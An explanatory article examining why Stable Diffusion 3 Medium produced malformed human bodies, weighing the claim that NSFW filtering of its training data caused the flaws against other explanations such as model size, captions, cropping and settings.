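# Stable Diffusion 3 Medium's malformed human bodies and the dispute over safety filtering as the cause

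## The release of SD3 Medium and the malformed bodies

Stable Diffusion 3 Medium (SD3 Medium) is a text-to-image model, which generates pictures from written descriptions called prompts. The British company Stability AI released it for download on 12 June 2024, and users found almost at once that it often drew people with missing, extra or fused limbs. The most notorious pictures came from prompts for a woman lying on grass. Many users blamed the company's removal of sexual images from the training data. Other proposed explanations are the model's small size, its training, and the tuning that came afterwards. The cause matters to developers because, if filtering out pornography also spoils a model's pictures of clothed people, they need to weigh that damage when deciding what to filter.

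### How an image model learns

SD3 Medium is a diffusion model, so it makes pictures by removing noise. It is trained on a very large collection of captioned images. For each image, the training software adds random noise and feeds the result to a neural network together with the caption. The network predicts how to get back towards the clean image. The software compares that prediction with the right answer and slightly adjusts the network's parameters, the 2 billion numbers that make up the model.

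Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, the research paper behind Stable Diffusion 3, mix image and noise along a straight line. If $x_0$ is the image, $\epsilon$ the noise and $t$ a number between 0 and 1, the network receives

$$z_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\epsilon$$

so that $t=0$ gives the clean image and $t=1$ gives nothing but static. From $z_t$, $t$ and the caption, the network estimates the direction $\epsilon - x_0$, which leads from the image to the noise. To make a new picture, the software begins with pure static and follows these estimates backwards in small steps, with the user's prompt in place of the caption. Different starting static yields a different picture for the same prompt, so a user can run one prompt twenty times and get twenty results. (The model does all this on a compressed version of the image,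 which a separate network expands into pixels at the end.)

The network learns about bodies from its training images and captions, with no built-in skeleton or rule that people have two arms. It therefore learns little about poses that seldom appear in that data.

The first and longest stage of this training is pretraining. Stability AI used 1 billion images for it, according to *Stable Diffusion 3 Medium*, the model card, or description, that accompanies the download. In the smaller stages that followed, together called post-training, the company used 30 million images chosen for their looks and subject matter, and 3 million images of preference data, which steers a model towards pictures people prefer.

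SD3 Medium has open weights, so anyone may download the model, run it on their own computer and train it further, within the terms of a licence. A version that a user has trained further on their own images is called a fine-tune, and fine-tunes explain much of users' loyalty to earlier Stable Diffusion models. 404 Media's *Stable Diffusion 3's Disastrous Launch Could Change the AI Landscape Forever* describes users training those models to reproduce particular art styles, the faces of real people, and pornography, then sharing the results on sites such as Civitai. According to 404 Media, mangled hands had largely become a solved problem by then, in good part because of these fine-tunes. SD3 Medium, a new base model, therefore faced a hard comparison in June 2024, because many users had spent the previous year with models in which other users had already fixed such faults.

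### What Stability AI promised

Users had good reason to expect Stable Diffusion 3 to outperform SDXL, which Stability AI had released in July 2023. The company previewed the new series in February 2024 and published the research paper in March. In the paper, Esser and colleagues reported that their largest models outperformed SDXL and OpenAI's DALL-E 3 in tests of prompt understanding and in people's preferences. In *Stable Diffusion 3*, its summary of the paper, Stability AI said the new system also beat two other commercial rivals, Midjourney v6 and Ideogram v1, at lettering and following prompts.

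These results were for the largest models, though, and the showcase pictures at the start of the paper came from a version with 8 billion parameters. Techzine's *Stable Diffusion 3 is a step back for AI images of humans* gives the planned range of the series as 800 million to 8 billion, which puts SD3 Medium near the small end. Stability AI kept the 8-billion-parameter version, Large, behind its paid interface, and The Decoder thought this was probably because the company was reportedly running out of money.

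Stability AI still made strong claims for the small model. In its question-and-answer page, *Stable Diffusion 3 Medium*, the company wrote that SD3 Medium outperformed SDXL with 2 billion parameters against "well over three billion", and offered this as evidence of how powerful the new design was. The full title of its launch post, *Announcing the Open Release of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium*, calls the model "Our Most Sophisticated Image Generation Model to Date". In the post, the company said it had successfully addressed problems with hands and faces that were common in other models, and gave part of the credit to a richer compression format for images. It also promised better spelling in pictures, a good grasp of long prompts, and easy fine-tuning from small sets of images. On launch day, The Next Web's *Stability AI launches Stable Diffusion 3* (2024) repeated the company's claim that the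 model overcame the usual flaws in hands and faces.

Stability AI's chief executive, Emad Mostaque, resigned in late March after quarrels with investors and waves of senior departures, according to Metz and Bergen (2024) in *Stability AI’s Emad Mostaque is out following an investor mutiny*. Days earlier, Forbes had reported that Robin Rombach, who led the team behind Stable Diffusion, was leaving along with fellow researchers Andreas Blattmann and Dominik Lorenz, as SiliconANGLE's *Emad Mostaque resigns as CEO of troubled generative AI startup Stability AI* (2024) recounts. All three co-wrote the Stable Diffusion 3 paper, so some of the people who had designed the system no longer worked at the company when SD3 Medium came out in June.

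### What users got

When the model launched, a user on Reddit's Stable Diffusion forum asked "Is this release supposed to be a joke?" and the post drew many upvotes. PetaPixel's *Stable Diffusion 3 AI Makes Eldritch Body Horror Abominations* collected some of the complaints. A user named quill18 had tried detailed prompts without success, then a very plain one, "photograph of a person napping in a living room". That too produced "Cronenberg-esque monstrosities", a reference to the director of body-horror films, even with the settings supplied with the model. Other users posted their results for a woman in a dress on the beach and a woman lying on a beach. The phrase that people remembered came from a second Reddit thread: "Why is SD3 so bad at generating girls lying on the grass?"

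Several outlets reported similar malformations. Techzine described people with three legs and arms that merge into legs, and 404 Media saw mangled hands and women with upside-down bodies. Xataka On's *The 'Compact' Version of Stable Diffusion 3 Is Here* showed a woman with four fingers on each hand. Ars Technica, whose early report most of the other outlets relied on, described other failures from prompts for a man showing his hands and a woman lying on the beach. People type prompts like these to try out a new model, and none of these prompts was for nudity or anything else that a safety filter targets.

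In *Girl lying on the grass*, a discussion on the model's download page, DIOcheng reported many failed attempts at that picture and noted that SDXL managed it very well. The replies are more mixed than the mockery on Reddit. One user found SD3 Medium much better than SDXL at lettering, following prompts and almost anything that isn't a person, and put its success with people at about 50-50. Another praised the textures and landscapes and called the model "just very bad at (human) anatomy for some reason". A third noticed that people facing the camera usually came out well, whereas profiles and other poses did not. One user disputed the model's strength outside human figures, posting several living rooms to show that SDXL handled furniture better. Users widely agreed that SD3 Medium was good at lettering, and PetaPixel reported the same view from users on both Reddit and X. This strength fits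 the model's design, in which text and image have separate sets of parameters and information flows both ways between them. Esser and colleagues credit this arrangement with better text comprehension and typography.

Nobody measured how often the model failed in those first weeks. Users choose which pictures to post, and a broken body gets more attention than a good one. PetaPixel quotes a user who got one decent image in twenty from a single prompt, far below the 50-50 figure, but neither figure comes with a set of prompts, an image count or a definition of "decent". Still, a range of people hit the problem independently with ordinary prompts, and several of them got good results from SDXL for the same request, which suggests that selective posting was not the whole explanation. It is safe to conclude that SD3 Medium had a real weakness with bodies, worse in some poses than in others, but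 this material doesn't show how large it was.

*Stable Diffusion 3* (Xu, 2024), a post for BentoML, which sells hosting for AI models, reports a small test in which SD3 Medium, SDXL and the older Stable Diffusion 2 each had three attempts at the same prompts. SD3 Medium did best on a pixel-art wizard with a line of hovering text, apart from a minor spelling mistake. For "A young woman lying on grass, brown hair, high resolution", SDXL produced the more realistic figures, though it had some trouble with the eyes. SD3 Medium drew decent faces but deformed hands and arms.

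Xu then added a negative prompt, which tells the model what to leave out, listing "distorted, disfigured, deformed, ugly". It didn't help, and some of the bodies came out incomplete. Longer descriptions of the woman's dress or of the wildflowers around her made no significant difference either. The results became more natural when Xu changed "lying" to "standing". Xu generated only three images per prompt and didn't score them, so the test can't establish much. But the woman, the hair and the grass stayed the same in that last comparison, so any explanation of the malformed bodies has to account for the effect of posture. Xu guessed that the training data held fewer people lying down.

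### The licence dispute

The people arguing about the model's anatomy were also arguing about what its licence allowed users to do. Stability AI had released SD3 Medium under a non-commercial research licence. Professional artists and developers needed a paid Creator License, and large businesses had to negotiate an enterprise licence.

On 17 June Civitai temporarily banned all Stable Diffusion 3 models from its site, together with any model trained on images made by Stable Diffusion 3. Its chief executive, Justin Maier, also had opinions about the malformed bodies but gave a legal reason for the ban. Civitai read the licence as giving Stability AI too much power over fine-tunes, and even over unrelated models whose training data included SD3 images. Stability AI's finances made this a practical concern. Maier worried that a new owner of the rights might demand fees a year later, or force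 most of the models off the site. Kent Keirsey, the head of the image-generation company Invoke, objected on similar grounds. Keirsey understood the licence to mean that a fine-tune would count as a derivative work and would not belong to the person who made it.

404 Media sent Stability AI questions for its article on the launch and got no reply. Later in June, Maier, Keirsey and the anonymous developer of ComfyUI, a popular program for running these models, announced the Open Model Initiative to build image, video and audio models under permissive licences. At that point the initiative consisted mostly of a chat server and a plan to set up governance. Its founders complained mainly about restrictive licences but also mentioned "compromised capabilities".

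The ban made a repair less likely, though it isn't evidence about why SD3 Medium drew people badly. Users had routinely fixed the faults of earlier Stable Diffusion models with fine-tunes, but the main site for sharing them now didn't allow any for SD3 Medium.

### Stability AI's answer

In early July, Stability AI conceded in its *License Update* that SD3 Medium "didn't meet our community's high expectations" and announced new terms. The new Community License, dated 5 July (Stability AI, 2024), made the model free for research and non-commercial use, and for commercial use by anyone with annual revenue under $1 million. The company also addressed Civitai's concern by promising never to ask users to delete fine-tunes or images as long as they complied with the law, the licence and its usage policy. It said it would not cap the number of images users could make.

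The same statement contains the company's only public account that summer of what had gone wrong with the images. Stability AI wrote that its initial testing before the release had indicated that SD3 Medium was in most cases a much better base model than SDXL in prompt adherence, diversity, detail and overall quality. Users then found "critical quality issues", which the company attributed mainly to poses and words that appeared too rarely in the model's training data.

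Stability AI was admitting that at least part of the fault lay in the training data, which agrees with Xu's guess about people lying down. But it didn't say why some poses were rare in the data, which is what users were asking. A filter may have removed the pictures that showed them, the original collection may have had few such pictures, or the captions may not have mentioned the poses. The company also gave no figures for the initial testing, so outsiders can't tell whether the testers tried people in unusual poses and missed the problem, or hardly tried them at all.

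The Decoder's *Stability AI apologizes for disappointing Stable Diffusion 3* reported the statement as an apology and led with its promise of a "much improved" version in the coming weeks. The next release, Stable Diffusion 3.5, came months later, in October. PetaPixel's *Stable Diffusion 3.5 Can Generate Pictures of Women Lying Down on Grass* (2024) noted that the company announced it with a picture of a woman lying on grass.

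## The case that safety filtering was the cause

Stability AI removed sexually explicit images from the training data of Stable Diffusion 3. Esser and colleagues write in their March 2024 paper that they did this with "NSFW-detection models" before training at scale. These models, also called NSFW ("not safe for work") classifiers, score how likely an image is to be sexually explicit. Developers delete every image that scores above a chosen threshold, so a lower threshold removes more images. Esser and colleagues give neither the threshold nor the number of images they deleted.

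Other developers publish how many images their safety filters remove. *MONET* (2026), an open collection of captioned images, excluded any picture that at least one of its classifiers flagged, even though this would also remove some harmless ones. Its safety filters removed about 2.5 million images, or 2.1%, and left 118.6 million. People who blame the filter in Stable Diffusion 3 have no such figures, so they have had to argue from the company's motives, an earlier model and the kinds of picture that went wrong.

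### Why Stability AI filtered

Earlier versions of Stable Diffusion were trained on parts of LAION-5B, a public list of more than 5 billion captioned images on the web. On 20 December 2023, Thiel's *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* reported that the list included many hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse. Thiel's team at Stanford mostly compared digital fingerprints of the listed images with databases of known abuse material, so the researchers did not have to look at the pictures. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reported that the images came from mainstream social media as well as adult video sites. LAION, the organisation behind the dataset, later released a cleaned version with 2,236 links removed, according to *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image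 Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025).

Fortune (2023) reported that Thiel also wanted websites such as Civitai to stop offering an older version of Stable Diffusion for download. Stability AI previewed Stable Diffusion 3 two months later.

Deleting the abuse images alone would not have solved the company's problem, because a model that has learned from ordinary pictures of children and from adult pornography can combine the two. A case study on the child-safety group Thorn, published by Partnership on AI (2024), lists this ability as one reason Stable Diffusion 1.5 was a uniquely high risk. Emad Mostaque had made the same point in 2022, more than a year before the Stanford report, in a message quoted in The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*: "You can't have children and NSFW content in an open model." The company would have to remove one or the other.

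Releasing a model's weights openly gives a company a reason to filter the training data strictly. The company can block prompts and check pictures when the model runs on its own servers, but not when it runs on somebody else's computer. Describing the filters for its DALL-E 2 model in 2022, OpenAI explained that developers can always teach a model something new later, but making it forget is much harder. Esser and colleagues cite this work to support their own filtering.

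### How a filter could spoil pictures of clothed people

One explanation is that an image model needs pictures of unclothed bodies to learn how bodies fit together. Clothes hide where the thigh meets the hip and how the shoulder turns. Art students draw nudes for much the same reason. A network that trains only on clothed people has to infer the joints from how the cloth hangs, and would presumably do worst where limbs fold or overlap, as they often do when someone lies down. Because the same parameters help draw every person, the weakness might also spread to hands and faces.

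The other explanation is false positives, which are images without nudity that a classifier wrongly flags as explicit and the filter then deletes. If many of the explicit pictures used to train a classifier show people lying down with bare arms and legs, it may also flag a sunbather, or a woman in a summer dress at a picnic. The filter would then delete ordinary pictures of the poses that SD3 Medium drew badly.

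Safety classifiers can wrongly flag many safe images. According to *LAION-5B* (2022), the paper that introduced the dataset, one early classifier caught 96.45% of the unsafe images in a test and wrongly flagged 7.96% of the safe ones. The testers counted merely "sexy" pictures as unsafe, so flagging a suggestive picture of a clothed person could count as correct.

Safety filters can also remove some kinds of image more than others. OpenAI's filters for violence and sexual content removed roughly 5% of the DALL-E 2 dataset, and most of those images broke no rule. In the captions that remained, "woman" was 14% less frequent than before filtering, and "man" was 6% less frequent. OpenAI suspected that the original collection showed women in more sexualised contexts, and that the classifiers might be biased as well. It reduced both changes to about 1% by giving more weight in training to the kinds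 of image that the filters had made rarer. Esser and colleagues mention no such correction in their description of the filter. OpenAI didn't report a count for poses, but a filter that reduces mentions of women more than twice as much as mentions of men could plausibly treat lying and standing people differently too.

Developers could easily miss that a classifier wrongly flags many pictures of one pose, because its overall error rate can still be low. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a collection holds 200 million harmless pictures of people, and 2 million of them show someone lying down. The classifier could wrongly flag 40% of those 2 million but only 1% of the whole collection.

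| Invented example | Before filtering | Wrongly removed | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| People lying down | 2 million | 0.8 million (40%) | 1.2 million |
| People in other poses | 198 million | 1.2 million (0.6%) | 196.8 million |
| All pictures of people | 200 million | 2 million (1%) | 198 million |

A developer who checks only the bottom row sees a loss of 1% and has little reason to worry. A general quality test would hardly detect the damage either. If 1% of the test prompts ask for someone lying down, and the model spoils 60% of those pictures instead of 20%, its overall failure rate rises by 0.4 percentage points. This would fit Stability AI's statement that SD3 Medium had done well in testing before its release.

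There is an obvious objection, which is that 1.2 million pictures of people lying down is still a lot. Losing 40% of them might not be enough to wreck the pose. But the overall rate puts almost no limit on how bad the loss could be. If $s$ is the share of pictures that show someone lying down, the overall false-positive rate is

$$r_{\text{all}} = s\,r_{\text{lying}} + (1-s)\,r_{\text{other}}$$

With $r_{\text{all}}$ and $s$ both at 1%, $r_{\text{lying}}$ could be anything up to 100%. At 95%, the filter would leave only 100,000 reclining figures, and the total loss would still be 2 million pictures. Only a count by pose would show whether the filter had removed reclining figures disproportionately, and Stability AI hasn't published one.

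### Justin Maier's argument

Maier, Civitai's chief executive, was the best-known advocate of the filtering explanation. In *The Evolution of Image Gen with SD3*, a post from just after the launch that 404 Media attributes to him, he compared the new model to Stable Diffusion 2. He wrote that Stability AI had rushed to clean up its data after the first Stable Diffusion and removed so much that Stable Diffusion 2 struggled with realistic humans, and that something similar "may have happened" with SD3 Medium. The post's example was a picture of Superman lying in the grass.

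Maier thought the company was protecting itself from liability and trying to wipe away the "mark of shame" of its earlier models. That motive is plausible given the pressure Stability AI was under, but the argument contains no information about what was in the training data.

Maier had given a more technical argument in December 2023. In *I interviewed the founder of Civitai*, the journalist Goldman describes him explaining that anatomical concepts overlap inside a model, so leaving out penises affects other things and "fingers look funny now". His evidence came from Civitai's users, who had trained models on better faces, eyes, hands and genitals, often to make pornography. When they merged these models into others, the merged models were better at drawing people in general. This evidence comes from experience with a great many models, but the users were adding several kinds of pictures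 of people at once, so the improvement doesn't show that the nudity made the difference. Maier also had a commercial interest in the argument, since his site hosts sexual material and he was defending that decision in the interview.

404 Media reports that Maier said in this interview that filtering had made SDXL worse at bodies too. The attribution looks doubtful, because Maier never names SDXL in the text of the interview reposted as AIPressRoom's *Civitai founder champions open source, downplays AI deepfake porn*. He describes a backlash over nudity in the original Stable Diffusion, after which the company retrained "from the ground up" on much less content and ended up with a model that "could not render good looking people". That description fits Stable Diffusion 2.0 at least as well. SDXL could draw a woman lying on grass, so if he did mean SDXL, the claim would weaken his case against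 SD3 Medium by showing that filtering doesn't have to ruin that pose.

### Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0 on 24 November 2022. LAION had provided a classifier that scores each image from 0 (safe) to 1 (unsafe), and recommended a threshold of 0.5, according to *Into the LAIONs Den* (2023). The *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card* gives Stability AI's threshold as 0.1 and calls it "conservative". Stability AI therefore also removed images scoring between 0.1 and 0.5, which LAION's recommended threshold would have kept.

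Users complained at once, though only some of the complaints were about bodies. Users accused the company of censorship, and a group called Unstable Diffusion planned to raise money for models without restrictions. Others were angry that they could no longer imitate particular artists or get good likenesses of celebrities. AssemblyAI linked the filter to a "relatively reduced ability to depict humans", in an assessment quoted by Techzine. Many users stayed with version 1.5, which remained popular for explicit pictures, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

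Stability AI accepted part of the criticism within two weeks. The company wrote in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) that its sexual-content filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", so users had to work harder to get good pictures of people. It had made the filter less aggressive to reduce false positives, and it promised better anatomy and hands in version 2.1. This is the best evidence for the filtering explanation, because the developer itself linked the filter to worse pictures of people.

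The company raised the threshold from 0.1 to 0.98, so that the filter deleted only the pictures that the classifier was almost certain were unsafe. According to the model card reproduced in Microsoft's *stabilityai-stable-diffusion-2-1*, the company trained the finished 2.0 model for another 55,000 steps at 0.1 and then for 155,000 steps at 0.98. (A step is one adjustment of the parameters. The card's paragraph on training data still gives only 0.1, apparently because the company copied it from the card for 2.0.) A smaller variant had 220,000 extra steps at 0.98, according to Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v2-1-base Model Card*.

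Version 2.0 had been trained for about 1.7 million steps, so the 155,000 steps with the looser filter added less than a tenth to its training. If the bodies improved as much as the company suggested, fairly brief training on the pictures previously filtered out was enough to undo much of the harm.

Comparing 2.0 with version 1 is a poor test of the filter because too much else changed. Stability AI trained 2.0 from scratch, on images that another program had rated as attractive, and offered a higher resolution. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release* also announced a new text encoder, the component that turns a prompt into numbers the image network can use. Version 1 used OpenAI's encoder, and 2.0 used LAION's OpenCLIP. Fortune (2022) reported that Mostaque blamed this switch for the trouble with artists and celebrities, and the data cleaning only for the loss of sexual images. The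 new encoder could also have made prompts about people less reliable.

Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1 are much easier to compare because they share the same architecture and text encoder. But Stability AI lists three changes in 2.1 (more data, more training and a looser filter), and it never tested them separately. It also published no measurements of anatomy for either version.

Even if the looser filter accounts for all of the improvement, it is still unclear how the strict one did its damage. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.98 brought back wrongly deleted pictures of clothed people. It must also have let in a good deal of nudity, because it was far looser than LAION's recommended 0.5, which was meant to exclude the most explicit images. Stability AI credited the reduction in false positives, but the two effects can't be separated because both changes were made in the same training run.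 If false positives were the problem, developers could fix it with a better classifier and still keep pornography out, but that wouldn't help if a model needs nudity in its training data.

### Clothed figures and negative prompts

Most of the notorious pictures from SD3 Medium show clothed people, which counts against the idea that the model failed because it lacked nudes. The web is full of pictures of clothed people whose arms and legs are plainly visible, and a model should be able to learn from those that a person has two of each. A lack of nudes also doesn't easily explain why the woman in Xu's test looked more natural when she was standing. She was clothed in both positions, and a filter that removed all nudity would have removed standing nudes too.

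False positives account for the effect of posture much better. They could also partly explain why social media users found, as ITC.ua reported, that failures were most common with grass or water in the background, since people tend to wear less on beaches and lawns. But scenery can't be the only factor, because quill18's person napping in a living room also came out badly. Hands are harder to explain this way, because a classifier is unlikely to mistake a picture of a man holding up his hands for pornography. For hands, the filtering explanation needs something like Maier's claim that a gap in one part of the anatomy spoils the others.

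OpenAI had run a fairly direct test of filtering before it trained DALL-E 2. It trained two versions of an earlier image model, GLIDE, with identical settings, one on the full data and one on the filtered data. The filtered version produced less explicit material, as intended. It also drew almost nothing but men when asked for "a ceo". OpenAI called this bias an unexpected side effect and didn't mention malformed bodies. That counts a little against the filtering explanation, but only a little, since OpenAI doesn't describe a check for anatomy and its filter may have been milder than Stability AI's. (A controlled experiment in 2026 looked at the question more closely.)

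404 Media reported one further oddity. Some users got better bodies from SD3 Medium when they put adult terms in the negative prompt. At each step of making a picture, the software asks the network for two estimates, one based on the prompt and one based on the negative prompt. It then exaggerates the difference between them:

$$\hat{v} = v_{\text{neg}} + w\,(v_{\text{prompt}} - v_{\text{neg}})$$

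Here $w$ is a number above 1 that sets how strongly the software pushes the picture away from the negative prompt. If the user leaves the negative prompt empty, the software uses blank text. Adult terms in the negative prompt therefore steer the picture away from whatever the network associates with them.

If the trick works, the network's representation of sexual content probably overlaps with that of the bad pictures of women lying down. Filtering could cause this overlap by removing most good examples, so that the network learned about both from a small and odd remainder. Moving away from one would then also move it away from the other. But the terms may instead have led to more clothing and more upright poses, which SD3 Medium drew better anyway. Training after the filter could also have given the network bad associations with sexual words.

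The negative-prompt trick doesn't show that the filter removed everything sexual. If anything, it suggests that some sexual material remained, because a network trained without any would have little to steer away from. The text encoders would still turn the words into a distinct signal, though, because they had their own earlier training. Less heavily filtered models can also respond strongly to negative prompts. Stability AI said in 2022 that negative prompts "worked wonders" with version 2.0 and worked even better in 2.1, after it had loosened the filter.

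404 Media gives no prompts, pictures or counts for the observation, so the effect may not be real. Xu's negative prompt, which had no adult terms, did not help. That hints that the adult terms may have mattered, but Xu's test was very small. Anyone with the weights could check by generating a few hundred pictures from the same starting noise, using negative prompts that contain adult terms, unrelated words or nothing, and having people count the limbs without knowing which prompt was used. They would also need to record the poses, because better anatomy would prove very little if the women were no longer lying down.

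## Staff accounts and causes other than filtering

In July 2024, Stability AI attributed the bad images mainly to poses and words that were too rare in the training data. That statement is the only traceable explanation from anyone at the company. Four people with ties to Stability AI might have been able to say more: its former chief executive, Emad Mostaque; comfyanonymous, the developer of ComfyUI; and two others known online as mcmonkey4eva and Lykon. They may well have discussed the cause on Reddit, X or a chat server, but no remarks from them have been traced, and a second-hand version without the original wording is weak evidence.

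Of the four, comfyanonymous has the best-documented job. He told Latent Space, a podcast about AI engineering, that he was a software engineer with a background mostly in web development. Stability AI hired him in June 2023 because it wanted to chain two SDXL models together, which his program could already do. In a post for ComfyUI (2024) on 18 June, six days after SD3 Medium came out, he confirmed that he had resigned. The post is about Comfy Org, the venture he was starting with mcmonkey4eva and four other developers, and does not explain the bad anatomy. It is unclear whether he or mcmonkey4eva had any part in training the model. Esser and colleagues signed the Stable Diffusion 3 paper with their real names, so the absence of the two online names from the author list doesn't show that neither was involved.

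In the same interview, comfyanonymous said that an earlier model, Stable Cascade, was ready about three months before its release but was held up by red teaming, in which testers try to make a model produce harmful content. By this account, safety testing could delay a release at Stability AI, but that doesn't show whether anyone altered SD3 Medium to make it safer.

Mostaque's only traceable remark from that June is about the licence. Diffusion Digest's *The Prodigal Son Returns, SD3's Civitai Hurdles, SD3 Best Practices* (2024) reports that he suggested going back to the previous terms. Other supposed admissions have no source. For example, a commenter in Vlad135's Hugging Face discussion thread *It didn't get any better* wrote that the company had "now admitted it is a beta model". The quotation offered as proof, "2B(eta) is all you need", looks like a joke about the model's 2 billion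 parameters.

The July statement does not rule out the filtering explanation. Staff made no traceable remark blaming safety changes after pretraining, a flawed training run or users' prompts, so support for those explanations has to come from other evidence.

### Safety changes after pretraining

Stability AI could have pretrained a sound model and then damaged it while trying to stop it from drawing nudity. A developer can train a pretrained model to respond to sexual prompts with harmless images, but the parameters that draw a naked body also help draw a clothed one. If the training changed those parameters too much, the model might fail on prompts that resemble sexual ones, such as a woman lying on a beach, but still draw a standing portrait correctly. One user in DIOcheng's thread described roughly this pattern, saying that ordinary prompts worked but anything remotely close to what a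 safety team might object to turned the whole picture into a mess.

This explanation can account for the effect of posture even if the pretraining data had no shortage of reclining figures. Stability AI also writes in the model card that it applied safety measures from the start of pretraining through fine-tuning and deployment, which gives the explanation a little support. But the company doesn't name the measures, and the sentence describes its general approach to "each model". Some of the measures may have been filters on its own servers, which can't affect a downloaded copy. The explanation also doesn't easily account for the man showing his hands or the person napping in a living room, because neither prompt is sexual. Only Stability AI could settle the question, by comparing the model before and after post-training.

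### Prompts and settings

Some users blamed other users for the malformed bodies. In a thread on Lemmy, a network of discussion forums, j4k3 posted a good picture of a woman lying in grass and argued that it would have been impossible if a filter had removed the subject. The user needed a long chain of attempts to make it and admitted to "cherry picking for sure". The picture shows that the model had learned something about the pose, but it is weak evidence against filtering, because even a strict filter would probably miss many such images. Needing a long chain of attempts for an ordinary request is also a fault in the model.

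To get better results, Diffusion Digest advised users to write plain English sentences, keep pictures to about 1 megapixel and avoid certain sampling methods, the procedures that turn noise into a picture. It also warned that SD3 largely ignores negative prompts. If so, the reports of better bodies with adult terms in the negative prompt may reflect only random variation between pictures. Bad settings surely spoiled some early results, but quill18 had used the settings supplied with the model, and Xu's longer descriptions of the woman on the grass made no significant difference.

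A missing text encoder could also have contributed to the malformed bodies. SD3 Medium uses three text encoders, and one of Stability AI's download packages leaves out the largest, T5, to save memory. Esser and colleagues tested the effect of removing T5 from their 8-billion-parameter model. Raters liked the look of the pictures just as much without it, but preferred the version without T5 only 46% of the time for following the prompt and 38% of the time for lettering. Leaving out T5 should therefore harm lettering most, yet users praised SD3 Medium's lettering and complained about its people.

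### Model size and the image encoding

The remaining explanations depend on the Stable Diffusion 3 paper, which came out three months before the weights. Stability AI may have changed its methods in between, so the paper may not describe SD3 Medium exactly.

Esser and colleagues set a model's size by its depth $d$, the number of processing blocks that the image passes through. The width of each block is $64d$, so the number of parameters grows roughly with the cube of the depth. The 2-billion-parameter model has a depth of 24 and the 8-billion-parameter model a depth of 38, and indeed

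$$\left(\tfrac{38}{24}\right)^3 \approx 4$$

A smaller network has less capacity for uncommon patterns. Drawing someone lying down requires it to represent foreshortened limbs and which leg passes behind the other, and it might lose this ability before the ability to draw standing portraits. That would fit the observed failures fairly well.

The paper shows no sudden drop in quality at 2 billion parameters. As the models grow, prediction error falls smoothly and scores on tests of prompt understanding rise. SD3 Medium was also good at lettering and textures, so a general lack of capacity can't fully explain its malformed bodies. The model's small size probably made a shortage of reclining figures in the training data more harmful.

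The compressed image format may have made images harder for the small model to generate. A separate network shrinks each 8-by-8 block of pixels to a short list of numbers, and Esser and colleagues tried lists of 4, 8 and 16 numbers. With 16, the restored picture is much closer to the original, which is why Stability AI credited the format with better hands and faces. But the image model then has to predict 262,144 numbers for a picture of 1024 by 1024 pixels, four times as many as with lists of 4. A model that is too small might produce realistic skin texture on a malformed body.

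Esser and colleagues tested this by training models of different depths on each format. The 16-number format needed a larger model, but its disadvantage against the 8-number format became negligible at a depth of 22. The 2-billion-parameter model has a depth of 24. This is evidence against the explanation, but the margin is small. They also measured quality with FID, which compares the overall statistics of generated and real pictures and could miss a problem confined to a few poses.

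### Training at high resolution

Esser and colleagues first trained their models on images of 256 by 256 pixels and then moved to larger ones. At that stage the training could become unstable. The problem lay in attention, the mechanism by which each patch of the picture draws on the others. The network computes a score for every pair of patches from two lists of numbers, a query $q$ and a key $k$, and turns the scores into weights:

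$$w_{ij} = \frac{e^{\,q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{n}}}{\sum_l e^{\,q_i\cdot k_l/\sqrt{n}}}$$

Here $n$ is the length of each list. If the scores grow too large, almost all the weight goes to a single patch. The part of the network drawing a knee might then get hardly any information from the hip or the foot, and the figure could easily end up with an extra leg.

Esser and colleagues fixed this instability by rescaling the queries and keys before multiplying them, and showed that this worked on a 2-billion-parameter model. The alternative, computing with more precise numbers, was about half as fast. Severe instability would presumably also have ruined the landscapes and lettering that users liked. Milder instability is harder to rule out, because the demonstration doesn't establish that the weights released in June included the fix, and Stability AI later advertised the same rescaling as a feature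 of version 3.5.

Resolution also affects how much noise the model needs. A given amount of noise hides less of a large picture than of a small one, because the large picture has more pixels showing the same thing. For pictures of 1024 by 1024 pixels, Esser and colleagues therefore replaced each noise level $t$ with

$$t' = \frac{3t}{1+2t}$$

so that a level of 0.5 becomes 0.75. The factor of 3 is called the shift. The model settles the broad layout of a picture while the noise is still heavy, so too small a shift would leave it too few steps for arranging a body. Raters in the paper strongly preferred shifts above 1.5. Users could change the shift themselves, and Diffusion Digest recommended experimenting with it to make compositions tidier. Again, quill18's results with the supplied settings suggest that a poorly chosen value wasn't the main problem.

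### How the developers chose, cropped and captioned the images

Esser and colleagues removed sexual content and also images that their rating software scored as unattractive. Such software might score a carefully posed portrait higher than a snapshot of someone sprawled on a lawn. If so, this filter would have made reclining figures rarer in the training data, even if the filter for sexual content removed none of them by mistake. But many professional photographs show people lying down, and the paper reports neither the cut-off score nor the number of images removed.

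They also removed near-duplicates, to stop the model from reproducing its training images. The software sorted the collection into 16,000 clusters of similar images and looked for close matches within each. This could remove most of a photographer's series of the same model on the same grass. Deduplication is a weaker explanation for the malformed bodies than the other filters, because it keeps at least one image from each set of matches and mostly affects images that were already common.

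Cropping is a less obvious possible cause. To save computing time, Esser and colleagues compressed all the images once, before training, and cropped each one to a square around its centre. In a wide photograph of someone lying down, this can remove the head and feet while the caption still describes a whole person. But the same crop can also cut off the head of a standing person in a tall photograph, so it doesn't easily explain why the model drew standing people better. Later training on larger images also used a range of picture shapes, which should have partly corrected the problem.

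The captions could also have failed to teach the pose. Half of them were the original texts from the web, and CogVLM, a program that describes pictures, wrote the other half. If CogVLM tended to write "a woman in a meadow" without mentioning that she was lying down, the model would have had few chances to connect the word "lying" with the posture. This would fit Stability AI's remark about rare words, since a pose can be common in the images but rare in the captions. Esser and colleagues warned that synthetic captions might make a model forget concepts the captioning program didn't know, so they kept original texts for half of the captions.

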